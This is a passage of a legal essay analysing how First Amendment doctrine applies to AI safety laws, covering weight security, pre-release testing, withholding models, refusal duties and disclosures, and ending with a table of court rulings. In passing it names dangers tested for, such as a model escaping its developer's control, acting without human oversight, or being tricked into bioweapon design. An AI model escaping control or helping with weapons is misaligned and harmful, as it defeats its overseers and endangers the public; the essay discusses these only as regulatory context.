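A ban on the lock-picking lesson is hard to classify because the government can truthfully say that it wants to prevent burglary, which is conduct, but it does so by stopping someone from explaining how to pick a lock. The Court considered a similar law in a terrorism case.

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support" to a group the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. In 2010 the maximum sentence was normally 15 years in prison. Material support includes money, weapons and explosives, but also training, expert advice, services and personnel. Two American citizens and six organizations wanted to support the lawful activities of two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. They planned to teach members of the Kurdish group how to resolve disputes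 peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations for relief. They sued to avoid prosecution.

The government argued that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, so the *O'Brien* test should apply. According to Cole (2013), a law professor who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, the government did not claim that the law could pass a stricter test. All the justices rejected the government's argument for the *O'Brien* test, but six still upheld the law.

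In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the law usually had nothing to do with speech. But these plaintiffs wanted to talk to the two groups, and whether they could do so depended "on what they say." Teaching a specific skill or giving advice based on specialized knowledge would be a crime, but passing on general knowledge would not. For these plaintiffs, he wrote, the conduct covered by the law "consists of communicating a message."

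Roberts relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen had worn a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. People usually break such a law by fighting or making noise, but Cohen broke it only through the words on his jacket, so the Court reviewed his conviction as a punishment for speech. A law that usually regulates conduct can therefore be a content-based restriction when the state applies it to someone because of what his words say.

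A government might now use the billboard case to attack part of this reasoning, because the line between specific skills and general knowledge is the same for every topic. A person who taught the Kurdish group plumbing would seem to break the law as surely as one who taught it international law. But Roberts also pointed out that the plaintiffs would have broken the law only by teaching, and that the government objected because of what their students would learn. That point does not depend on topics. The Supreme Court relied on the terrorism case again in *Chiles v. Salazar* in 2026 and described it as requiring strict scrutiny, though Roberts had written only of a "more demanding standard."

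The government won because the justices trusted its account of the facts. The plaintiffs said that peaceful training would advance only the groups' peaceful work. Congress had found that terrorist organizations were so tainted by their criminal conduct that any contribution "facilitates that conduct," and the State Department agreed in a sworn statement. Roberts explained that outside help frees a group's own resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate, which helps it recruit members and raise money. He added that the Kurdish group could use peace talks to gain time before new attacks and could spend any relief money it obtained on arms. American help could also anger Turkey, an ally fighting the group.

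Most of this was prediction, but Roberts wrote that demanding hard proof would be "dangerous" when the government was trying to prevent attacks, because officials often have to rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." He also emphasized that the plaintiffs could still join the groups, praise them in public and lobby for their causes, as long as they acted independently. He declined to say that Congress could ban independent speech that helped terrorists, or that it could apply the same ban to support for domestic organizations.

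Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, argued that the government had not shown how lessons in peaceful advocacy would lead to violence. If the problem was that the lessons made a group look legitimate, he reasoned, independent praise would do the same, and the law permitted that. He would have read the statute to punish this kind of speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would assist terrorist acts.

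Breyer's proposal was in effect a less restrictive alternative. Roberts rejected it as an interpretation of the statute because Congress had deliberately required less. In his First Amendment analysis, he did not consider whether a narrower law would have worked as well. The case therefore helps governments argue that they can restrict speech to prevent a disaster without waiting for one, but it is weaker evidence of how ordinary strict scrutiny works. Justia's commentary also cautions that the facts are too distinctive to suggest a broader trend.

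### Data about doctors and advice from counselors

A year later, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont argued that a law restricting the sale of data did not regulate speech. Pharmacies keep records of which drugs each doctor prescribes. Companies such as IMS Health bought these records, analyzed them and sold reports to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. The law prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed.

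Vermont argued that the records were a commodity. A federal appeals court had earlier accepted a similar argument about a New Hampshire law and compared such data to beef jerky. Justice Kennedy, writing for six justices, rejected that comparison. He wrote that creating and sharing information is speech, because facts are the starting point for much of what people need to say about science and public affairs.

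Kennedy's opinion is slightly narrower than its reputation. He wrote that there was "a strong argument" that the prescription records were speech, but he did not have to decide whether the Court should make an exception for them. Vermont's law was content-based either way, because it let universities and other researchers obtain records that marketers could not. The legislature had also openly said that it disliked the marketers' influence on doctors. Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had kept the records confidential from nearly everybody to protect doctors' privacy.

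Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Kagan, considered the law an ordinary regulation of business. Kennedy agreed that governments can regulate commerce even when that affects speech. A law against racial discrimination in hiring, for example, can require an employer to take down a sign that says "White Applicants Only," because the sign is part of an illegal hiring practice. But the drug companies' sales visits were legal, and Vermont wanted to make them less persuasive.

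The Supreme Court explained this distinction more fully in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the challenge to Colorado's law against conversion therapy for minors. The lower courts had used rational-basis review because they saw the law mainly as a regulation of treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected that approach because a state could also describe teaching or protesting as an activity. A court should instead ask whether the law restricts speech only because the speech is "integrally related to unlawful conduct," or restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content.

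A law against offering to sell illegal drugs restricts speech that is part of a crime. A ban on outdoor fires restricts expressive conduct for a reason unrelated to content, even when police enforce it against someone burning a flag. Colorado's law, as applied to Kaley Chiles, did neither. The changes her clients wanted to make in their own lives were legal, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give the same advice. The state objected to what Chiles said, since she could help a client accept being gay but could not help the same client try to change.

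Gorsuch also discussed two kinds of content-based law that can avoid strict scrutiny even when they apply to professionals. A state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in its commercial speech, and courts generally review such requirements less strictly. A state can also regulate speech that accompanies a physical act, such as by requiring a surgeon to explain the risks before an operation. Outside these exceptions, a law that compels people to deliver the government's message is content-based. California lost a 2018 case because it required pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

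Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that Colorado was regulating medical care, which Chiles happened to provide through speech. She warned that the majority's approach would endanger other rules about treatment. Gorsuch answered that her approach would have allowed a state to punish counselors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them when the American Psychiatric Association still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder.

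His example is a good reason to distrust laws that favor one opinion, but a weaker reason to distrust laws that regulate a subject without taking sides. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, made this point in a separate opinion. She agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint but thought a viewpoint-neutral law about what doctors and counselors say would be a harder case. The Court had sometimes relaxed its review of content-based laws that posed no real risk of censorship, as it did for a trademark rule in 2024. Only two justices signed this opinion, so a government cannot count on it. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reported that the majority sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

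### Laws that require permission first

Some laws require people to get an official's approval before they speak. Courts are especially suspicious of these prior restraints, because an official can silence someone without proving to a judge that the speech is harmful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), for example, the Court overturned an order that barred a newspaper publisher from putting out any more "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" issues.

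A requirement to get permission is not always a prior restraint in this sense. The New York bookstore owners compared their closure to the order in *Near*, but the Supreme Court treated it differently because the owners could sell the same books at another address and nobody had decided in advance that any particular book was forbidden. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court noted that a general requirement to get a building permit is rarely an effective tool of censorship. But it struck down an ordinance that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the sidewalk, because the ordinance applied directly to circulating newspapers and set almost no limits on the mayor's decision.

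The justices disagreed about prior restraint in *Ward*. Marshall thought giving a city employee control of the sound was the same as censorship. He argued that a city silences a band whether it refuses a permit or grants one and then turns down or distorts the music. The rule gave the technician no detailed standards, and no judge could review a decision made in the middle of a song.

Kennedy answered in footnote 5 of the majority opinion that the question was whether a rule authorizes officials to suppress speech in advance. The prior restraints that the Court had struck down all let officials deny the use of a place before anybody spoke. New York's rule let the city keep a concert from being too loud but not forbid it. The technician could physically turn the sound off, but a government always has the physical power to silence people, and the city had adopted the rule partly to avoid having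 to shut off the sound.

His definition is easier to apply than Marshall's, and it keeps ordinary supervision of a public stage from raising a serious constitutional problem. But under that definition, footnote 5 does not protect a law that lets officials refuse permission in advance, so such a law needs a different defense.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court considered a Chicago rule that required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Organizers who wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana received some permits and were refused others. They argued that the city had to follow the procedures the Court had imposed on film censors in 1965, which require an official who wants to ban a film to act quickly, go to court and prove there that the ban is justified.

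Justice Scalia rejected this argument for a unanimous Court. A film censor reads the script or watches the film and decides whether the public may see it. Chicago's officials managed the use of parks, and a soccer team or a large picnic needed the same permit as a political rally. The city therefore did not have to go to court every time it refused a permit. But Scalia still required standards clear enough to guide the official's decision and let a judge review it. Chicago's rules met this requirement. They let the city refuse a permit only for listed reasons, such as a conflicting event or unpaid damage from an earlier one, and required it to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal in writing.

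The organizers' concern was partly justified, because the ordinance said officials "may" refuse a permit for the listed reasons, so they could overlook a problem for a group they liked. Scalia agreed that such favoritism would be unconstitutional but thought courts should deal with it if a pattern appeared. A group treated unfairly may need several refusals before it can prove the pattern.

### How to classify a statute

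A statute often contains several duties, and a court may classify them differently, so these questions apply to one duty at a time and to one person who has to obey it.

1. **What would this person have to do to break the law?** If the answer involves no expression, as with prostitution in a bookstore, the First Amendment usually does not apply. It may still apply if the law singles out speakers, like the tax on ink, or if officials are using it as a pretext.
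2. **Would the law apply differently if the person spoke on another subject or gave another message?** If so, it is content-based, and strict scrutiny normally applies. A law that compels a particular statement is also content-based. Check for an exception, such as speech that is part of a crime, factual disclosures in commercial speech, or the partly protected material in *Paxton*.
3. **Would the harm still occur if nobody understood the speech?** If the harm depends on what an audience learns, feels or believes, the law is probably content-based even if its text is neutral. Noise, litter and blocked doorways do not depend on understanding.
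4. **If the law burdens expression but the text and the reason are both neutral, does it fit its purpose closely enough?** This is the question for *Ward* and *McCullen*.
5. **Does the person need permission before speaking?** Ask this whatever the earlier answers were. A neutral permit rule needs clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. If officials approve or reject speech because of what it says, the government will have a much harder time defending the law.

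## Where the duties in frontier AI safety laws fall

The duties in frontier AI safety laws concern a model's weights, its outputs and what its developer tells the public. A court may have to decide whether weights and outputs are anyone's speech before it classifies any of these duties, and lawyers disagree about whether they are.

### Are weights and outputs anyone's speech?

Three law professors argued against First Amendment protection for model weights while California's legislature was considering a safety bill, SB 1047. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) say that nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. Training produces the numbers automatically, and leading experts needed months to begin working out what was happening inside one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expression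 when someone means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. On the professors' account, a file of weights meets neither condition.

Outputs look much more like speech, but the professors doubt that they are any human's speech. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. It can call Paul the best Beatle even when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. In a longer article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024), one of the three compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children. Salib still thinks outputs deserve some protection, because people benefit from hearing them and can use them as tools for writing. Courts apply roughly intermediate scrutiny to rules about tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

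Other scholars base protection for AI output on the rights of the people who make and use the models. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, were "inclined to say yes" to protection, mainly because of users' rights. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, sets out the argument in more detail. Developers choose the training data, adjust the model and add safeguards, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's direction without writing the articles. Users have a right to listen even when the speaker has no rights, which is why a state could not ban Aristotle's books. Users also speak with a model's help, and courts have protected tools that people use to prepare speech, such as cameras for recording the police.

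The argument from developers' choices works for only some outputs. If a company trains its model to stay neutral on abortion, the model's answers on that topic reflect a human decision. But companies usually try to prevent their models from producing a recipe for nerve gas, so such a recipe is a poor example of a company's views unless the company deliberately sells an uncensored model. Four Supreme Court justices have raised similar doubts about automated decisions. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts has made an expressive choice about any particular post. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls this approach legally wrong and unworkable, and argues that choosing guardrails is itself an editorial decision.

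Listeners have a stronger claim, though Salib and Barthold disagree about it and rely on different Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. Salib relies on *Kleindienst* to argue that a legitimate reason is enough to justify a restriction when the speaker has no rights, and he reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. Barthold relies on *Lamont* and considers *Kleindienst* "a wash." Barthold has the better argument about people reading at home, because the Court described the postcard rule as a limit on the addressee's own First Amendment rights, while *Kleindienst* rested on the federal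 government's power over immigration, which no state legislature has.

Courts have only begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, prefers this focus on users. If protection depended on whether a human wrote or adopted the words, someone would have to distinguish human text from machine text, which no tool can do reliably. Governments might demand proof of identity instead, and could cite *Paxton* to call it an incidental burden. These problems are a good reason not to adopt a general rule that AI output is never speech, but they matter less for frontier safety laws, which apply to known companies. Branum acknowledges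 that rules for a known chatbot provider need not require sorting human text from machine text.

Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes that courts look at evidence of human involvement, such as how much of the training data people wrote and how much users' prompts shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to human involvement.

A state would be unwise to rest its defense on the claim that outputs are nobody's speech. Even Salib and colleagues accept that some laws about outputs violate the First Amendment, such as a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. On the other side, Volokh expects the ordinary distinction between content-based and content-neutral rules to apply. The claim that weights are speech is weaker than the claim that outputs are, and courts have considered a similar claim before.

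### What code does and what it says

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, the program's source code and instructions in English. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and a computer has to translate it into ones and zeros, called object code, before running it. The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to "export" the paper, the source code or the instructions. Under later rules, posting encryption software online generally counted as exporting it.

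In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The panel held that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because officials had unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judge reviewing their decisions. The government argued that it cared only about what the code could do. Fletcher replied that a small amount of "direct functionality" could not cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. Less than five months later, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Lawyers still cite the opinion, but it is not binding precedent.

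Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained such code, but required a license for an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest, and that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harm is real. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that standard, because the government had just amended them.

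The most useful of these cases for AI is about DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption film studios used to prevent copying of their DVDs. A Norwegian teenager and two collaborators wrote it in 1999. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program with an article about it. Federal law prohibited trafficking in technology designed mainly to get around such protections, and a judge ordered Corley to take the program down.

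The Second Circuit upheld that order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Judge Newman agreed that code can be speech, but he distinguished the information DeCSS gave programmers from what it made a computer do. Congress had regulated only what the code made a computer do, so the law was content-neutral. He compared it to a ban on selling keys that open jail cells, which would still be neutral if some of the keys had slogans on them.

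Newman also distinguished code from a blueprint or a recipe, which has no effect until a person reads it, understands it and decides to act. A program can take effect after a single click. Model weights resemble DeCSS in this respect, because a computer can run them without anybody understanding them. They are also less expressive than source code, since no programmer wrote them for others to read. A model's written instructions to a person are more like a recipe.

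*Corley* was decided before *Reed* and *McCullen*, so a court today would have to add two steps. First, it would start with the statute's text, whereas Newman relied on Justice Kennedy's statement in *Ward* that the government's purpose controls. The copyright law mentioned no topic and defined the banned technology by what it did, so it would probably still count as neutral. Second, under *McCullen*, the government would have to explain why punishing people who made illegal copies would fail. Newman dismissed that alternative because a neutral law need not use the least restrictive means. The studios' evidence supported a good explanation, which was that anyone who received the program could instantly send perfect copies around the world. Corley had not suggested a less restrictive way to stop that. The government could give the same explanation for a model whose weights are on the internet.

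### The four laws

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four laws. The June 2024 version, which Salib and colleagues describe, required a developer either to certify that it had "reasonably exclud[ed] the possibility" that its model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions to stop people from using those capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

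The laws that states then enacted rely much more on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act were both signed in late 2025, according to the *Daily Herald*, and the California law took effect in January 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the two laws have similar requirements. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the law firm Akerman describes as the first such requirement in any state.

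The Illinois law's definitions resemble those in California's, and its wording shows how closely these statutes combine conduct with speech. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before the governor's signature, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Implementing the framework is mostly conduct, while publishing it is speech. The state leaves most of the framework's substance to the developer but can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones.

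### Securing the weights

The Illinois framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer." Securing model weights is not expression, and the duty is the same whatever the model generates. A court could treat this duty, like the bookstore closure in *Arcara*, as a rule that does not regulate expression and uphold it under rational-basis review.

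A developer would have to argue that the Illinois law singles out speakers, as Minnesota's tax on ink did. The law applies only to models "designed for generality of output," and most of these produce text and pictures. The developer could add that weights are information and that sharing information is speech under *Sorrell*. But the law identifies the models by computing power, and its security duty covers only unauthorized transfers of unreleased weights, so it does not stop a developer from publishing its own. An employee who leaked weights in protest would be in much the same position as someone who stole a manuscript to print it.

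The neutral reading is much stronger here. Even if a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the state would have little to explain, because the rule restricts almost no speech and no alternative could restrict substantially less.

SB 1047 would have placed a heavier burden on developers who wanted to publish their models' weights. Salib and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably could not take the required precautions once anyone could download the model. The security rule would therefore have in effect restricted these developers from releasing their weights.

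### Testing before release

Illinois developers must describe how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk," and how they review the results "as part of the decision to deploy" it. They must then follow the process they described. On the neutral reading, the assessment is a product test, like a car crash test. The state does not tell the developer what the model may say, and a duty to test does not by itself keep any model off the market.

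Two of the three dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk concern what a model does. One is a cyberattack or serious crim​e that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight," and the other is the model escaping the control of its developer or user. A tester can look for both by putting the model in a sealed computer system and watching what it does. The tester may read the model's messages, but neither danger depends on the model persuading or teaching a reader.

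The other danger is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers look for this by asking the model questions and judging its answers, so whether the model is dangerous depends on the subject of those answers. A developer could compare itself to the bookseller in *Smith v. California* (1959), whom a Los Angeles ordinance held responsible for an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, leaving the public with fewer to read. Barthold argues that pressure on AI companies restricts their users in the same way.

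The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Illinois developer only has to examine samples and is not liable for every answer the model gives. A court will probably see the testing duty as a regulation of product development as long as a bad result has no specific legal consequence. If the law bans the sale of models that fail, the developer can challenge the testing duty and the ban together, and the ban is much harder to defend.

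### Withholding a dangerous model

SB 1047 could have kept some models off the market. For example, if experts had tricked a model into designing a new biological weapon, the developer would have had to add adequate controls or not release the model. Illinois reaches a similar result less directly. If a developer's framework says it will hold back any model above some level of capability, the developer must do so.

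Salib and colleagues defend a duty to withhold a model's weights by comparing it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which the state can enforce even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. In their view, the state restricts weights for what they make possible, not for what they express. *Corley* supports this view, particularly when the danger is that the model will break into computers or act on its own.

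A developer could answer that the state banned the model because of a few of its possible answers and so suppressed all the others. A model that can help someone make a virus can also help millions of people write letters, learn French and criticize the government. *Ward* supports this argument even if the law is neutral. Under its footnote 7, a city may not ban all leaflets because a few become litter, and most of a model's answers are harmless too.

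How well the state can respond depends on how the developer releases the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a limit on publication may be the only measure that works. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests and block them, and the state would have to explain why that would fail. This is difficult but perhaps possible, since Salib and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no reliable method could stop users from getting around a model's safeguards. SB 1047 partly dealt with the problem by letting developers take precautions instead of certifying that the model had no dangerous capabilities.

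The Illinois bill also bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee, which resembles a licensing requirement. It is ordinary registration if officials must accept any complete statement. But if officials could reject a statement because they disliked the model's output, a developer could object to the requirement as a prior restraint, as Bernstein objected to the export rules.

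### Making a model refuse

A duty to refuse is the hardest of the five duties to describe as neutral. The Illinois framework must explain how the developer is "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks," but the requirement doesn't specify which mitigations. Training a model to decline certain requests is an obvious one. SB 1047 would have put more direct pressure on developers to do this, because a developer that could not certify its model as safe would have had to prevent dangerous uses of it.

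A rule that a model may not explain how to make a nerve agent depends on the subject, since it would not apply to an explanation of how to make soap. The harm also depends on what the reader learns, since instructions in a language the reader does not know would be useless. Under *Reed* and *McCullen*, both points suggest that the rule is content-based. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* states the usual consequence, that laws regulating a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny.

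Salib accepts part of this objection, conceding that the only way to know whether an output contains an attempt to hack a power plant is to read it. But he relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that kept adult theaters out of most of a city. Officials had to know what kind of films a theater showed, but the Court treated the law as neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime in the neighborhood. Salib argues that a safety law is likewise meant to prevent mass death, not to suppress anyone's ideas.

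*Renton* does not fit the nerve agent rule very well, because the city worried about what happened around the theaters, not that the films would teach the audience how to commit crimes. Roberts also wrote in *McCullen* that harm from the direct impact of speech on its audience is not a content-neutral justification. And under *Reed*, judges examine a law's text before its purpose, so a good purpose may not save a rule whose text is content based.

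A better reply for the state is that dangerous capability is a function, like the ability of DeCSS to unlock a disc. How far this works depends on what the model does, and Salib's power plant is a useful example:

- The model controls a computer and shuts down the plant itself. This is conduct, and nobody has to understand any words for the lights to go out.
- The model writes a program that shuts down the plant when the user runs it. This is close to *Corley*, because the program works even if the user cannot read it.
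- The model explains in English how an engineer could shut down the plant. This is a recipe, which Newman distinguished from code because it does nothing until a person understands it and acts.

The state can defend a rule against the first two as a regulation of what the model does. It has more trouble with the explanation. It could argue that "expert-level assistance," the Illinois phrase, describes a service. A model that spends weeks correcting a user's laboratory mistakes does the job of a hired chemist, and a chemist who knowingly helps build a nerve gas weapon commits a crime even if he only talks. This is a good argument when the user is building a weapon, because the assistance is then part of a crime. But a model often cannot distinguish that user from a student or a doctor, so a rule requiring it to refuse would restrict students and doctors too.

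The word "assistance" may also be only another way of naming a subject, like Gilbert's definition of political signs in *Reed*. "Assistance in making a nerve agent" covers almost the same outputs as "instructions for making a nerve agent." Similarly, in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court treated training for terrorist groups as speech when it consisted of talk, although the government still won.

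The content-based reading is therefore stronger for instructions to human readers. A state can still win if courts recognize an exception. Salib and colleagues think this kind of output would almost certainly fall within one, such as the exception for speech integral to a crime. Volokh is more cautious, calling the protection of accurate information that criminals can misuse "a difficult and unresolved question." Most refusal rules would fail if courts applied *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A model answering a chemistry question has no intent, and any attack might be months away. However, *Brandenburg* concerned a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, and technical instructions are a different kind of speech.

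The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Applying this exclusion requires comparing the model's answer with textbooks and websites, which makes the law look more content-based. But the exclusion also spares much harmless speech, so it would help the state prove narrow tailoring under either test.

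### Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

A law that makes a company publish something is content-based in the ordinary sense, because it requires the company to talk about a particular subject. The state can still avoid strict scrutiny if the required statement counts as commercial speech, which courts often define as speech that proposes a sale. Three Supreme Court cases set the rules for commercial speech, and each either sets a different standard for how closely a law must fit the state's goal or explains what that standard means.

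To save energy, New York banned electric utilities from promoting electricity use. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court held that a limit on truthful commercial speech about a lawful product must directly advance a substantial interest and be no "more extensive than is necessary" to serve it. It struck down the ban because the ban also stopped utilities from advertising devices that use electricity efficiently, and the state had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate.

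In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court held that "necessary" does not mean the government must use the least restrictive means. A state university had kept most businesses off its campuses, and the police arrested a woman who was demonstrating housewares to students in a dormitory. Justice Scalia wrote that the fit between the government's aim and its rule must be reasonable but need not be perfect, and that the burden must be in proportion to the benefit. The university still had to justify its rule, and the case went back to the lower courts.

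The test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is more lenient but covers less. The Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might owe court costs. A rule that makes a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its services is valid if it is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court declined to require the least restrictive means because a disclosure rule is usually the milder alternative to a ban.

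These tests could produce different results for the same safety plan. Suppose a developer proves that a confidential plan filed with the state would prevent just as many accidents as a published one. Under strict scrutiny, the publication rule fails if preventing accidents is its only purpose. Under *Central Hudson* as *Fox* interprets it, the state can keep the rule if publication has a real benefit proportionate to its burden, perhaps because customers can compare developers. Under *Zauderer*, the confidential alternative hardly matters. To escape the least-restrictive-means requirement for a disclosure duty, the state therefore has to prove that the speech is commercial, not that the law is content-neutral.

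Illinois can reasonably argue that it is. A developer sells access to its models, and the plan describes how it makes them safe. The law does not tell the developer which risks to worry about most or require it to agree with the state. Akerman considers the required disclosures closer to factual information than to ideological positions, and loosely compares the law to securities regulation. A developer that already includes the required information in its usual technical documentation satisfies the duty to publish a transparency report.

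The developer could reply that a safety plan is not advertising and that catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit decision that applied strict scrutiny to a California law because it required online businesses to "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. A summary of catastrophic risk also requires judgment, since nobody can measure the chance that a model will help kill 50 people. Other courts have refused to apply *Zauderer* to cancer warnings about which scientists disagreed. Illinois can respond that the children's case involved judgments about other people's speech, and that developers explain their own assessments in their own words. Still, a court is more likely to apply *Central Hudson* than *Zauderer* to the risk summaries, as a judge did with California's law on training data.

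The audit rule is somewhat more vulnerable to legal challenge. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, even if the auditor found serious faults. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message than of those that only explain how a product works. The state would answer that the auditor is independent of the government and that the report covers whether the company kept its own promises.

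Incident reports are easier to defend. A developer in Illinois must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, giving the date, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Illinois exempted these reports from its public records law, so the developer does not have to deliver a message to the public. The duty is content-based in the sense that it concerns one subject, and a report to an agency does not propose a sale. But the same is true of a factory's accident report, and applying strict scrutiny here would endanger much ordinary regulation, the kind of result Justice Breyer warned about in *Austin*.

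The Illinois bill's section on safety frameworks also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk," unless they make it reasonably and in good faith. The state should be able to apply this rule to a company that misleads customers about its product, because misleading commercial speech is not protected under *Central Hudson*. But if a chief executive plays down the risk in a newspaper essay opposing regulation, the statement looks much more like political speech, and the state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny to punish it.

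## How courts have handled speech challenges to AI laws

No court appears to have ruled yet on a free speech challenge to the catastrophic-risk mandates in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The same seems true of the new state laws on companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a user's friend or partner. But judges have ruled in challenges to at least eight other state laws about AI or the algorithms behind online services.

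The level of scrutiny decided the result in three of the eight challenges. In two others, a judge refused to block the law because the challengers had waited too long, had not shown urgent harm, or lacked standing (a personal stake in the dispute that entitles them to sue). Other factors decided the remaining three.

| Law | Main rulings | What decided them |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on election deepfakes | A judge struck it down in August 2025 | Strict scrutiny |
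| California AB 2655, on platforms that host election deepfakes | The same judge struck it down in August 2025 | A federal statute that protects websites |
| Minnesota's election-deepfake law | A judge refused to block it in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed in 2026 | Standing, delay and harm |
| New York's law on disclosing algorithmic pricing | A judge dismissed the challenge | The standard for commercial speech |
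| California AB 2013, on training data | A judge refused to block it in March 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech |
| Colorado's AI Act | A judge reportedly paused enforcement in April 2026 | A temporary order |
| California SB 976, on personalized feeds | A judge refused to block the feed rules in August 2026 | The feeds were not the companies' speech |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | A judge refused to block it in September 2026, and an appeals court paused it in October | Delay and harm, then an order without reasons |

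### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He then challenged election-deepfake laws in two states, winning in one and losing in the other.

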